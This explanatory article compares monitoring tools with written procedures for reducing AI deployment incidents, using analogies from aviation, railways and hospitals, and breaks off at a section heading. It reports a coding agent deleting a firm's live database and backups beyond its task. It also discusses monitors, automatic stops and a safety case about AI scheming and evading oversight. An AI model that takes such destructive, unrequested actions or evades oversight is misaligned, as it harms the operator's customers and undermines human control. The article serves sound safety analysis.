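# How measurement and monitoring tools compare with written procedures in reducing AI deployment incidents

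## What the comparison is between

Organisations that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) systems can spend money on tools that test the systems, measure what they do and monitor them in use, or on people to write policies, checklists and instructions. The question is which prevents more incidents for the same money. Nobody appears to have published a trial directly comparing the two in AI deployment, so much of the argument relies on older industries, such as mining and construction, that have long had to make a similar choice.

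A company might give an AI agent access to its database of customer bookings so that the agent can remove duplicates. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. The agent might delete or leak records that nobody asked it to touch. If the company can afford only one safeguard, it could choose a written usage policy, a monitor that watches the agent's commands and messages the staff when one looks wrong, or a program that blocks bulk deletions, whoever orders them.

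A similar incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses. The firm was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24 the agent deleted the firm's live database and its backups with a single call to Railway, the company that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds. Jacobs explains in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. The agent also had access tokens with broad permissions. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to collect a car. Early accounts described a lasting gap of about three months in the data, but Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports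 that the firm recovered its data two days later. These accounts are based on public posts by the firm's founder, Jer Crane, who had by then contacted lawyers, so they give only one side.

### Incidents, instruments and procedures

An *AI deployment incident* is an event in which an AI system in use, or under test with access to real systems, causes harm or acts outside what its operator authorised. The PocketOS deletion did both, on Crane's account. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an employee tells the agent to delete old bookings, the agent selects some current ones as well, and the employee notices before they are deleted. Some events could fit either category, such as a forbidden deletion that another program blocks. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology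 (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) relay the complaint that "AI incident" lacks a clear definition, which matters for any attempt to compare tools and procedures by counting incidents.

Raw incident counts are also misleading when some companies use AI more than others. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure, such as agent runs, users or deployment-years. A company with three incidents in 30,000 agent runs has a rate of 1 in 10,000. A company with one incident in 1,000 runs has a rate ten times higher, even though it had fewer incidents.

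An *instrument* is any tool that measures or monitors a system, from a gas detector to a test of an AI model. The two kinds that matter most for AI are evaluations and monitoring. An *evaluation* is a structured test of an AI system, usually before release. For example, the booking company might run its agent against a dummy database a thousand times and see how often it deletes the wrong thing. *Monitoring* is repeated or continuous observation of a system in use. Rao and colleagues give two reasons why an evaluation before release cannot replace monitoring. Developers mostly run evaluations in controlled settings that lack the variety of real use, and an AI system may behave differently when it receives the same input twice.

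NIST's definition of post-deployment monitoring is broad. The post-deployment period begins once a system is in at least partial working operation, and monitoring means any type of measurement during it, potentially continuous: tracking, evaluation, data collection, information gathering. From three workshops and 87 papers, Rao and colleagues drew up six categories:

- Functionality monitoring: whether the system continues to work as intended.
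- Operational monitoring: whether the infrastructure under it gives consistent service.
- Human factors monitoring: whether the system is transparent to the people who use it and gives them output of high quality.
- Security monitoring: where the system is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring: whether it adheres to laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring: its wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing.

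The monitor in the booking example would fall under functionality, or perhaps security. All six categories are kinds of measurement, so a company could do all six well and still have nothing that stops a deletion.

For that it needs an *automatic stop*, a device or program that blocks or halts an action without waiting for a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, describes one that it calls an "invariant monitor", though it does more than monitor. A small second model or a simple rule-based checker runs in parallel with the agent and blocks any action that breaks a condition fixed in advance, for instance that no data may go to an address outside an approved list.

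A *written procedure* is a rule, checklist, policy or instruction in words. In AI deployment, it can be addressed to staff or to the AI model. "Never give the agent the password to the live database" is a rule for engineers, and it works if they know it and follow it even when busy. A company can also write "never delete records without asking" into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives with each task. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, contrasts prompts of this kind with rules that developers train into the model beforehand. Models follow prompted rules inconsistently. Training makes their behaviour more consistent, though not perfectly so, but an operator cannot change a trained-in rule as easily as a prompt. A trained-in rule is a borderline case because it starts as text and becomes part of the model. It still belongs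 with written procedures because it makes a forbidden action less likely without blocking it.

PocketOS's agent did have a rule of this kind. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprints a text the agent produced afterwards, which quotes an instruction never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. (Git is a program that tracks versions of code.) The deletion went through Railway's interface, not git, so the rule, read literally, did not cover it. A model's account of its own error is also weak evidence of what caused the error, because the account is itself generated text. Crane concluded, in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing", which seems right as a description of what a prompt can do mechanically.

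### From detection to action

Preventing harm from a hazard takes four steps. Someone or something has to detect the hazard, alert a person or program that can respond, decide what to do, and act before the harm occurs.

Mining has had time to spell out these steps, as a US mine safety rule shows (Code of Federal Regulations, *Automatic fire warning devices; actions and response*). Sensors measure carbon monoxide, a sign of fire. When the level at any sensor reaches 10 parts per million above what is normal there, the system must sound a warning both where miners may be in danger and at a staffed post on the surface. The post must have a map and a telephone or equivalent link to every miner at risk. The instrument detects and alerts, and the rule ensures that someone is on duty with the means to decide and act. According to *Warning signs*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE),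 an alarm must first alert the operator and then help with an accurate and prompt diagnosis, and designers have to allow for people misreading it.

AI monitoring often seems less complete. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly.

The booking company's three options cover different steps. The monitor detects and alerts. The policy can name who receives the alert and give that person authority to shut the agent down, which helps with deciding and acting, but it doesn't detect anything. The program that blocks bulk deletions covers all four steps, because whoever wrote the blocking rule made the decision in advance. A chain that includes a person is only as fast as that person, and each further step adds a chance of failure. The whole event at PocketOS lasted nine seconds, so an employee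 alerted in the first second would probably still have been reading the alert when the data was deleted.

### The hierarchy of controls

Occupational safety ranks safeguards in a standard five-level *hierarchy of controls*, and employers should work down from the top. The table's workplace examples come from *Identifying Hazard Control Options* (2025), by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), and *Hierarchy of Controls*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Both cover bodily hazards at work, so the right-hand column is an analogy.

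| Level | What it does | In a workplace | For the database agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Working at ground level instead of at height | No access to the live database |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with a milder one | Plant-based ink instead of solvent-based ink | Access to a copy of the data only |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard from reaching the worker | Machine guards, interlocks | A program that refuses bulk deletions |
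| Administrative controls | Change how people work or what they know | Procedures, training, signs, smoke detectors | A usage policy; a monitor that messages staff |
| Personal protective equipment | Reduces harm to a worker who meets the hazard | Hard hats, respirators | No close match; separate backups limit the loss |

Elimination comes first because a hazard that has been removed cannot harm anyone. In software, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* points out, an agent that cannot call outside services cannot leak data through them. Substitution needs care because the replacement may carry its own risks (a copy of the customer database still contains the customers' names and addresses). Engineering controls leave the hazard in place but block it from causing harm. An interlock, for example, keeps a machine from running while its guard is open. Administrative controls rely on people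 doing the right thing at the right time. Protective equipment comes last because it does not reduce the hazard and protects only a worker who wears it correctly every time.

CDC explains the order by how much human effort each level requires. The top three levels control exposure "without significant human interaction", while administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. Engineering controls can cost more at the start but tend to cost less to run, especially when they protect many workers. Elimination and substitution may be the cheapest options if they are considered at the design stage. A comparison of spending on tools and on written procedures therefore depends on the period it covers, because a policy that costs little to write can still cost money to carry out.

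### Why tools against paper is the wrong line

Some instruments sit on the lower levels with written procedures. OSHA's examples of administrative controls include backup alarms, smoke detectors and computer messages, alongside checklists and training. Some of these devices are quite sophisticated, but each only gives a person information, and the protection depends on what the person then does. The booking company's monitor belongs in this group, while a program that blocks the deletion belongs with interlocks.

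An older OSHA worksheet, *Identify Control Options*, makes the same distinction for a single machine, a power press that could cut off a worker's hand. It counts a light curtain (a set of beams that stops the press when a hand breaks them) as an engineering control and warning signs as an administrative one. In mining, the same kind of sensor can fall into either category, depending on whether it is connected to the machine's brakes. *Proximity Detection*, a page from the US mine safety agency (MSHA), describes systems that detect people close to heavy machinery. Underground versions are often built to stop the machine, whereas those on surface vehicles typically only give a warning.

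Approval gates are a mixed case because the gate is a program but a person makes the decision. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends requiring explicit human approval before an agent deletes files or moves money. A person who approves forty requests a day may stop reading them. But if nobody responds, a gate leaves the deletion waiting, whereas an alarm lets it go through.

Some schemes rank alarms above procedures. *MIL-STD-882C*, an older US military standard, ranks warning devices below safety devices and above procedures and training. One American industrial standard does much the same with a six-level hierarchy, according to *What is a safety 'control'?*, a recent review of the field by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell. They also found authors who class alarms as "hard" controls together with physical barriers, and others who class instrument readings and warnings as "behavioural"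 barriers because a human has to intervene. So an alarm may well be more effective than a sign on the wall, but no scheme that ranks alarms separately treats them as equal to a device that acts by itself.

Evidence that guards and interlocks prevent injuries supports using automatic stops. It supports spending on monitors only to the extent that someone connects them to a stop, so crediting the success of interlocks to "measurement" in general overstates the case for instruments.

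### What the ranking rests on

The hierarchy has less scientific support than its standing suggests. Raheemy and colleagues trace it to industrial hygiene, and an early formal version appeared in a 1955 accident prevention manual of the US National Safety Council. That version had three steps (eliminate the hazard, guard it, protect the operator with equipment) and did not include procedures. The review cites a 2020 study by Barnett, who examined 66 publications on safety hierarchies since 1952, including 21 versions of the hierarchy of controls, and concluded that the order came from consensus or speculation and was unsupported by research.

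Later evidence roughly supports the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) pooled 100 studies of 120 attempts to reduce workplace accidents. Sixteen were randomised trials, 30 compared groups before and after a change, and 54 followed injury figures over time. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, and most of all when they worked without a "decision-to-use", meaning that nobody at the site had to choose to switch them on. Safety training was ineffective without other measures. Combined programmes had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included an engineering control.

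The result is useful but coarse. Dyreborg and colleagues counted elimination and substitution among engineering controls, so their finding supports separating the top three levels of the hierarchy from the rest but does not test the order within those three. They rated only about a third of the studies as high quality, and their search ended in July 2015. They judged the evidence on administrative controls insufficient or limited, which does not show that procedures fail. They also had no separate category for measuring and monitoring. The best-supported part of the hierarchy is the idea that a safeguard works better when it does not depend on someone's decision, which applies equally to alarms that someone must answer and policies that someone must read.

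Raheemy and colleagues searched the literature for ways to tell whether a particular control works and found no consistent method. After an accident, investigators sort the controls into those that operated, those that people had but did not use, those that were missing, and those that were inadequate. They can also judge each control by five attributes: whether it performs its function, whether it is available on demand, how quickly it responds, whether it withstands the accident itself, and what triggers it. The PocketOS backups did not withstand the accident, since the event that destroyed the data destroyed them too. A monitor that messages staff would have responded too slowly.

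Analysts assessing risk before an accident estimate how likely an event is and how bad it would be, then add controls until the remaining risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be out of proportion to the benefit. Raheemy and colleagues stress that it takes judgement to decide where that point lies and whether a control is sufficient. They would rather base the decision about a control on something measurable, and they identify four features that recur in descriptions of real controls. The control was chosen for a specific hazard, it acts directly on the hazardous energy, inspectors can verify that it works, and it keeps working when people make mistakes. A usage policy and a staff alert both lack the last feature. A block on deletions has it, but deleting a booking involves no hazardous energy, and the reviewers state that AI risks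 lie outside the evidence they reviewed. They also excluded several papers on alert systems and on monitoring early warning signs because these did not treat control as a barrier against a hazard, so their review provides little evidence about what monitoring achieves.

OSHA offers a rule of thumb for employers who have to choose controls before the science is complete. If a hazard could cause severe harm and only procedures control it, they should treat the risk as high and address it early. By that standard, a live customer database protected only by a written rule would be a high priority.

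### Three positions

People who prioritize measurement and monitoring tools argue that money should go to evaluations, monitors and the automatic stops these can trigger. Their reasons are that people and models do not follow written rules reliably, and that nobody can manage a hazard they have not detected.

Those who put procedures first would spend money on rules, checklists and related training. They argue that these can cover hazards that no tool yet measures well, and that a tool is of little use to people who have not agreed how to work with it.

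People who favor using monitoring tools and written procedures together argue that neither prevents many incidents alone, because a warning has no effect if nobody has agreed how to respond, and staff who get no warning respond too late.

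## The case for measurement and monitoring first

The argument for putting instruments first has four premises:

1. Many incidents begin with a hazard that nobody noticed in time.
2. Instruments can reveal such hazards.
3. Once a hazard is visible, people or machines can stop it, governments can regulate it, and markets can put a price on it.
4. Instruments keep working when people forget a rule, are in a hurry or would rather ignore it.

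If all four hold, a company that can afford only one safeguard should buy a measurement or monitoring tool. The booking company, for example, is unlikely to write a useful rule against a kind of mistake it has never seen its agent make.

A measurement can prevent an incident directly, as when a sensor triggers a brake, or indirectly, by giving a regulator a number to enforce or customers a number to compare. The evidence for these two routes comes from different places, and people who support spending on instruments often switch between the two without saying so.

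### Measurement as the basis for regulation

In *Building technology to drive AI governance*, Jacob Steinhardt encourages technically skilled people who want to improve how society governs AI to build technology that changes what outsiders can know about AI systems and how hard it is to behave well. He prefers this to safety work inside an AI company, which he argues depends on its leaders' priorities and is therefore shaped by commercial pressure. He also prefers it to policy work, which he argues is crowded and makes little use of technical skill. Steinhardt is a professor at Berkeley and runs Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

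He opens with methane, which oil and gas operations leaked in large amounts until infrared imaging made the leaks measurable from space. Satellite images can now tie a leak to a particular operator, and operators repair major leaks within days of detection. The European Union later required satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

A chassis dynamometer simulates the resistance of the road, so a regulator can run the same fuel economy test on every car and get a repeatable result. Steinhardt credits this machine with making the US fuel economy standards possible. Once the ratings were standard, carmakers also began to use them as a selling point. Continuous measurement of carbon dioxide from industry made possible cap-and-trade schemes, in which companies need permits for what they emit.

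His food safety examples are more mixed. Genetic sequencing of bacteria lets investigators trace an outbreak to its source, which makes targeted recalls possible. Pasteurisation depended little on measurement. Subsidised milk depots showed that people would buy safe milk, commercial investment then brought the cost down, and mandatory standards significantly reduced typhoid outbreaks. Steinhardt includes it to illustrate his other mechanism, lowering the cost of good behaviour. In the hierarchy of controls it is closest to elimination, since heat kills the bacteria even if nobody measures them.

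Steinhardt then applies the argument to AI law, writing that "we can't regulate what we can't measure". The EU AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and California's law SB 53 has similar provisions. But developers largely choose how to measure their own systems, so a regulator cannot easily compare the results or show that one falls short.

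Some rules can be enforced without measurement. A regulator can require a fence around a machine, or backups on a separate storage volume, and send someone to check that they exist. Measurement becomes necessary when a rule sets a level of performance, such as miles per gallon or how often an agent may exceed its permissions. Many of the rules people want for AI are of this kind, so the argument for measurement still applies widely.

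The essay is less relevant to a company deciding how to spend a safety budget. Steinhardt compares building measurement tools with alignment research and policy work, not with writing procedures, and most of his examples concern pollution or disease across a whole economy. He also has an interest in the answer, because Transluce builds evaluation tools, including one called Docent. He acknowledges that METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, often spends person-months on a single set of evaluations. He expects the cost to fall as more people use such tools, as it did for solar power, but a company choosing this year still has to pay the current price.

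### Failures that look like normal work

Steinhardt's argument assumes that there is something important to measure. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential failures in deployed AI are quiet ones. The output looks plausible, several components contribute to the failure at once, the risk builds up over weeks, and people gradually stop checking. They use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. The gap widens over a long run of good answers, and a rare bad answer may come too late to close it.

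They list ten such problems and pair each with a control and a measure. For an agent that takes orders from the wrong source, the measure is the number of unauthorised tool calls, attempted or completed, per 1,000 calls. For an agent whose small errors have large effects, it is the average number of further changes that follow one mistaken call. For human reviewers, it is the share of planted errors they catch.

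The planted errors are a good example of what an instrument can add. Suppose an employee at the booking company approves nearly every deletion that the agent requests. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that this could mean the agent is very good or that the employee has stopped reading the requests. The approval rate is the same in both cases. If the company slips in a request to delete next week's reservations and she approves it, the company has evidence that she isn't checking requests carefully, which it could not have gotten from a policy document.

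Kasneci and Kasneci describe their paper as a perspective and their measures as illustrative, and they draw some of their evidence from simulations and staged attacks. They leave tests of whether the measures improve detection in practice for future work. The paper therefore gives good reasons to think that some hazards are hidden, but no evidence that measuring them lowers the incident rate. Many of the controls they list are also barriers, such as a separate program that authorises each action and tool permissions that default to refusal, so a company that followed their advice would not rely on measurement alone.

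### Three devices added to existing rules

Supporters have to look to older industries for evidence that instruments prevent harm. Aviation, railways and hospitals each added a device to a task that written rules already covered.

| Device | What it measures | What it does | Written rule already in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground proximity warning system, in aircraft | Height above the ground and how quickly the ground is getting closer | Warns the pilots | Follow the flight procedure and stay above the safe altitude |
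| Train Protection and Warning System, on British railways | Whether a train is approaching a red signal too fast or has passed it | Applies the brakes | Stop at red signals |
| Bar-code checking, in hospitals | Whether the drug and the patient match the order | Warns the nurse | Check the drug and the patient's identity |

### Ground proximity warning

In a controlled flight into terrain, a qualified crew flies a working aircraft into ground or water without realising in time how close it is. The Flight Safety Foundation describes one crew so occupied with a landing gear problem that they did not notice the autopilot disconnect, and the aircraft descended into the Florida Everglades. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, according to AOPA's *Enhanced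 ground proximity warning systems come of age*.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the system compulsory for US airlines in 1974, after some had begun to install it voluntarily. It used a radio altimeter, which measures the distance straight down. Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety* explains that the system therefore gave too little warning of a steep slope ahead.

The most detailed account of how it performed is *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985), from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). The CAA examined 17 crashes into high ground between 1976 and 1981, all involving large passenger aircraft that should have carried the system under international standards or recommendations. Nine did not have it. Another two did, but their airlines had disabled it so that they would match the rest of the fleet. The CAA judged that a warning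 would probably have allowed the crews to avoid nine of these 11 crashes, if they had responded correctly and in time.

That proviso matters because four of the other aircraft had a working system and crashed anyway. One crew responded correctly at once but had only six seconds. Another had 27 seconds and added power, but made a level turn when they needed to climb. A third had 13 seconds, stopped descending, flew level and clipped the top of a mountain. The CAA had too little information about the fourth. These cases don't show how often warnings fail, because a sample of crashes leaves out crews that heard the warning, climbed and landed safely. The CAA cites research for NASA that found such crews.

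In the review, the most common reason an aircraft was near high ground was that the crew had departed from instrument flight procedures, usually by mistake but sometimes on purpose. This supports the premise that an instrument helps when people don't follow a rule. The two disabled systems count against it, because an instrument still depends on people choosing not to switch it off.

By 1985 there were signs that such crashes had become less common in the United States, which complied with the international standard. The CAA saw no similar fall worldwide and suggested that countries without the requirement might explain the difference. The comparison is rough because some of the American improvement may be due to other changes. The Flight Safety Foundation also reports that, after the TWA crash, the FAA set up an incident reporting system and specified what pilots and controllers had to do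 when a controller cleared an aircraft for that type of approach.

A better device, introduced in the 1990s, compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can detect high ground ahead. *Implementation of Terrain Awareness and Warning System (TAWS)*, an FAA report (Potter, 2006), describes the 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 into a ridge near Cali, Colombia, which killed 159 people. Two government studies then concluded that the new system could have prevented 95 to 100 per cent of the accidents they analysed. The FAA required it on most US turbine-powered aeroplanes with six or more passenger seats by March 2005. Fourteen months later, Potter reported that no US-registered aeroplane with the system had ever had a crash of this kind.

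That record was short for such a rare event, and the two studies estimated what would have happened rather than recording what did. The longer record is also favourable. Uniting Aviation reports that the accident rate has fallen to a seventh of its 1998 level and that almost 99 per cent of flights now have some form of terrain warning. *Did Technology Improve Safety?*, an empirical study of these accidents, found that the situation improved after the device became compulsory in commercial aircraft. Most of the accidents involved general aviation, which includes private flying and which the requirement did not fully cover. Private pilots also differ from airline crews in other ways, such as training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the device. Better charts and training probably explain part of the sevenfold fall, but it would be surprising if they explained most of it.

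### Train protection

Railway staff call passing a stop signal without permission a *signal passed at danger*. The written rule against it is simple, but British drivers still broke it 291 times in 2014. Most of these events are harmless, and *Signals passed at danger*, from the British rail regulator ORR, attributes many to small misjudgements of distance or braking. But one at Southall in 1997 killed seven people, and another at Ladbroke Grove in 1999 killed 31.

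The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) uses electronic loops on the track before a red signal. If a train covers the distance between two loops too quickly, the system applies the train's brakes. It also stops a train that passes the red signal. A ministerial answer in Hansard (2003), the record of the British Parliament, distinguishes cases in which TPWS brakes before the driver has done anything from cases in which the driver has begun to brake but is still going too fast. TPWS therefore helps drivers who miss the signal or see it too late.

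Regulations made in 1999 required the railway to install the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), and installation finished in 2003. The system covered about 13,000 signals, or 42 per cent of the network, with a focus on junctions where trains could collide. The risk from trains passing red signals fell by more than 90 per cent in the 20 years to 2017, according to RailStaff's *Risk from trains passing red signals has been cut by 90%* (2017), citing figures from the industry's safety body, RSSB. By then, nobody had died in such an accident since Ladbroke Grove.

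TPWS was only one reason for the fall. RailStaff also mentions better briefing and driver training. The Train Protection Strategy Group's *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)* (2015), a draft by an industry committee, attributes the sharp fall in the 2000s to TPWS, the withdrawal of an old type of train known as Mark 1, and an industry-wide focus on the problem. The trains matter because the industry's risk score takes into account how bad a collision would be, including the type of train involved, so replacing old trains could lower the score even if drivers made just as many mistakes.

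Drivers did make fewer mistakes, but the change was modest. The group puts the rate at 0.82 red signals passed per million train miles in 2014, down 25 per cent from 1.10 ten years earlier. RSSB's *Train operations* reports that the number was rising again in the two years to 2022/23. These periods differ from those for the risk figures, but the contrast makes sense given how TPWS works. If TPWS stops a train just beyond a red signal, the train still counts as having passed it, even though it never reaches the junction. Most of the benefit seems to have come from making errors less dangerous rather than preventing them.

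RSSB's *Signals Passed at Danger* says that drivers may now be at the limit of human performance and that further large reductions are unlikely without new technology. This is some of the best evidence for putting measurement and monitoring first, because it comes from an industry that has worked hard on procedures and thinks it has little left to gain from them.

Even with an automatic brake, people still had to follow rules. In the early years of TPWS, some drivers reset the system after it had stopped them and drove on without permission. The industry responded with a clearer cab display and more training and briefing. In its risk model, the industry assumes that TPWS fails to protect a train 2 per cent of the time, counting both equipment faults and driver errors. The equipment itself is available about 99.98 per cent of the time. The 2 per cent is only an assumption, but it suggests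 that the industry worries more about how people use the system than about whether the equipment is available.

The railway's managers could also use its measurements to set a sensible limit on further spending. The group estimated that the remaining risk TPWS could influence was equivalent to 0.66 deaths a year, counting injuries as fractions of a death. Using standard values for a life and for damage to trains, it calculated that removing all of that risk would justify spending about £2.4 million a year. A company deploying AI agents could not do this calculation, because it has no comparable estimate of how often its agents cause harm or how much each incident costs.

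### Bar-code checking of medication

Of the three cases, only the hospital one is backed by a planned study. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010), Poon and colleagues compared units at a US academic medical centre before and after it introduced bar-code checking together with an electronic record of each patient's medication. Observers watched 14,041 doses being given, so the error counts did not depend on nurses reporting their own mistakes.

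Nurses made errors unrelated to timing in 11.5 per cent of doses without the system and 6.8 per cent with it, a relative reduction of 41.4 per cent. Two clinicians judged which of these errors could have harmed a patient, and the rate of those errors fell from 3.1 to 1.6 per cent. Timing errors became 27.3 per cent less common, but the rate of potentially harmful ones did not change significantly.

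The researchers also reviewed 3,082 transcriptions, in which staff copy a doctor's order into the medication record. Without the system, 6.1 per cent contained an error, compared with none with it. Bar codes are unlikely to be the reason, because the electronic record probably made copying by hand unnecessary. If so, the hospital removed the hazard instead of measuring it. The study cannot separate the effects of scanning from those of the new record, and it covers only one hospital and potential harm, not injuries.

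Nurses do not always follow the written rule to check a patient's identity. Barakat and Franklin (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning*, observed two similar surgical wards in a British hospital. Nurses made this check 74 per cent of the time on the ward without scanning, and more often on the ward with it. Scanning makes the check part of the task, so nurses have less to remember.

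A review of the research by Young, Slebodnik and Sands (2010), *Bar code technology and medication administration error*, was less encouraging. It found that bar coding did not unequivocally reduce errors, though it did reveal errors that standard methods missed. This supports the claim that instruments reveal hazards, but leaves open whether revealing them prevents errors. Even so, the share of US hospitals using bar codes at the bedside rose from 1.5 per cent in 2002 to 92.6 per cent in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

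### Whether measurement deserves the credit

TPWS worked largely because it acted automatically rather than because it measured anything. But the aircraft warnings and bar codes also worked, even though pilots still did the flying and nurses still made the decision. Both suggest that a warning alone can achieve more than its low place in the hierarchy of controls implies.

However, these tools were used in favourable conditions. The pilot who hears the alarm is already at the controls, knows to climb, and will die if the alarm goes unanswered. A nurse with a scanner is beside the patient with the drug still in hand. An engineer who gets a monitor's message about an AI agent may be away from the keyboard and unsure what the agent was supposed to be doing.

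Supporters of instruments can point out that an automatic stop has to measure something before it can act. Without its loops and timer, TPWS could not distinguish a train that is slowing down from one that is about to run through the signal. But this does not settle where the money should go, because measurement is sometimes the easy part. To block bulk deletions, the booking company's program only has to count the records in a command, which costs almost nothing. Nearly all the work is building the block and making sure that the agent cannot get around it. For the slow, hidden failures that Kasneci and Kasneci describe, finding something to count is the hard part, so the case for spending on measurement is much stronger.

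Another objection is that the law deserves the credit, because governments made both terrain warnings and TPWS compulsory, and a law is a written rule. Some airlines installed the terrain warning system before they had to, but years later the CAA found that more than half of the aircraft in its sample did not have it. It seems fair to say that the law determined how many passengers the devices protected.

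Supporters answer that some rules are much easier to enforce than others. An inspector cannot sit in every cockpit to check that crews stay above the safe altitude, but can examine and test the warning system that an airline is required to carry. In Steinhardt's fuel economy example, the regulator can go further and measure the result directly with a dynamometer. An instrument can let an outsider verify compliance with a rule that would otherwise depend on honesty. For AI, a contract might replace "the agent shall act responsibly", which a customer has no way to check, with a requirement that the agent make fewer than one unauthorised call per 1,000, which the customer could check in the logs.

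This is probably the most persuasive part of the case, but it has limits. Someone has to define unauthorised calls in writing before anyone can count them. Enforcement also tends to come after the event, so it prevents incidents only if companies change their behaviour in anticipation of it. Finally, a measured system may adapt to the test, which a mountain does not do. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises this problem for AI models.

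The three industries also added instruments to rules that people already knew well. Their results support spending the next pound on instruments once the rules are mature, as they are for train drivers. They offer little guidance to a company that gave an agent access to its database last month and has not yet decided what the agent may do. None of the studies reports what the same money would have achieved if spent on training or better procedures. The studies also describe only successes, and in some other trials monitoring changed nothing.

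Finally, all three devices monitor a system in use, when someone can still prevent the harm, whereas an evaluation tests the system before release. The industrial record supports spending on monitors that alert a person or trigger a brake in time, but gives much less support to spending on evaluations. The better argument for evaluations is Steinhardt's, that a standard test gives regulators something to enforce and customers something to compare. Those benefits depend on regulators and other companies using the test too, so a company that pays for a test alone may see little reduction in its own incidents.

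## The case for written procedures first

Supporters of written procedures argue first that they are cheap and quick to introduce. The booking company could write a rule this afternoon that no agent may change the live database, email it to everyone, and relax it next week if it proves too strict. A monitor takes longer to build and adjust. *The WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, makes a similar argument for a procedure used in operating theatres, calling it "inexpensive, low-risk, adaptable".

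Procedures can also cover hazards that no instrument detects. A sensor can't detect that the company's contract with a rental firm forbids it to pass driving licence details to an AI model, or that the only engineer who knows how to restore the backups is on holiday. A rule can require someone to check the contract and the engineer's availability before the agent starts work.

Rules also make particular people responsible. If the policy names the one manager who can give an agent access to customer data, she has a reason to ask what the access is for, and staff know whom to call when something goes wrong. Rules can also set out how to respond to a monitoring tool's readings. An engineer who learns that the agent has changed 400 records in a minute needs to know whether that is normal and whether he may shut the agent down without asking.

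Supporters also rightly point out that someone has to write down what counts as unauthorised before a monitor can flag it. But a company could write a single page of such rules and spend the rest of its budget on monitoring tools.

### What a model's test results leave out

AI researchers make a related argument about the evidence developers offer for a model's safety. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers never intended. The company argued that a model would need a basic understanding of its own situation and the ability to evade oversight as well as the most skilled humans can to cause such harm. Tests on stand-in tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short of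 these requirements.

Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the argument. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on those particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. This was partly because some of the tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and partly because the safety case was unclear about how the model would be used. It applied to "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run Search and Android. The risk would differ between the two, even though the model's test scores would be the same. The safety case also did not explain in practical terms how people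 would oversee the model.

The reviewers also argue that product tests alone cannot justify deploying a system capable of severe harm. They want evidence about the process and the organisation as well, as is already required in aviation, car manufacturing, nuclear power and medical devices. That would mean asking whether competent people follow a sound process, and whether anyone would listen if they raised a concern.

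The case for putting written procedures first rests partly on two software failures, which are meant to show that severe harm does not require unusual cunning. In 2012, a faulty release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, someone had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed. But better controls need not be written. A program that sends an update to a few hundred computers first, and halts if they crash, would also have helped CrowdStrike. So these cases are good evidence against relying on tests of a model's abilities, but weaker evidence for spending on procedures.

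The review is also limited because the reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which may have had unpublished supporting documents. They could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to make a deployment decision.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole company in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so even rigorous tests of an isolated model cannot support every claim a developer makes about safety. They want independent auditors to read governance records, interview staff and examine how the company makes safety decisions, but also to monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically and continuously. They also worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

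Neither paper measures whether companies with better processes have fewer incidents. Medicine has tried to answer that question directly.

### The surgical checklist

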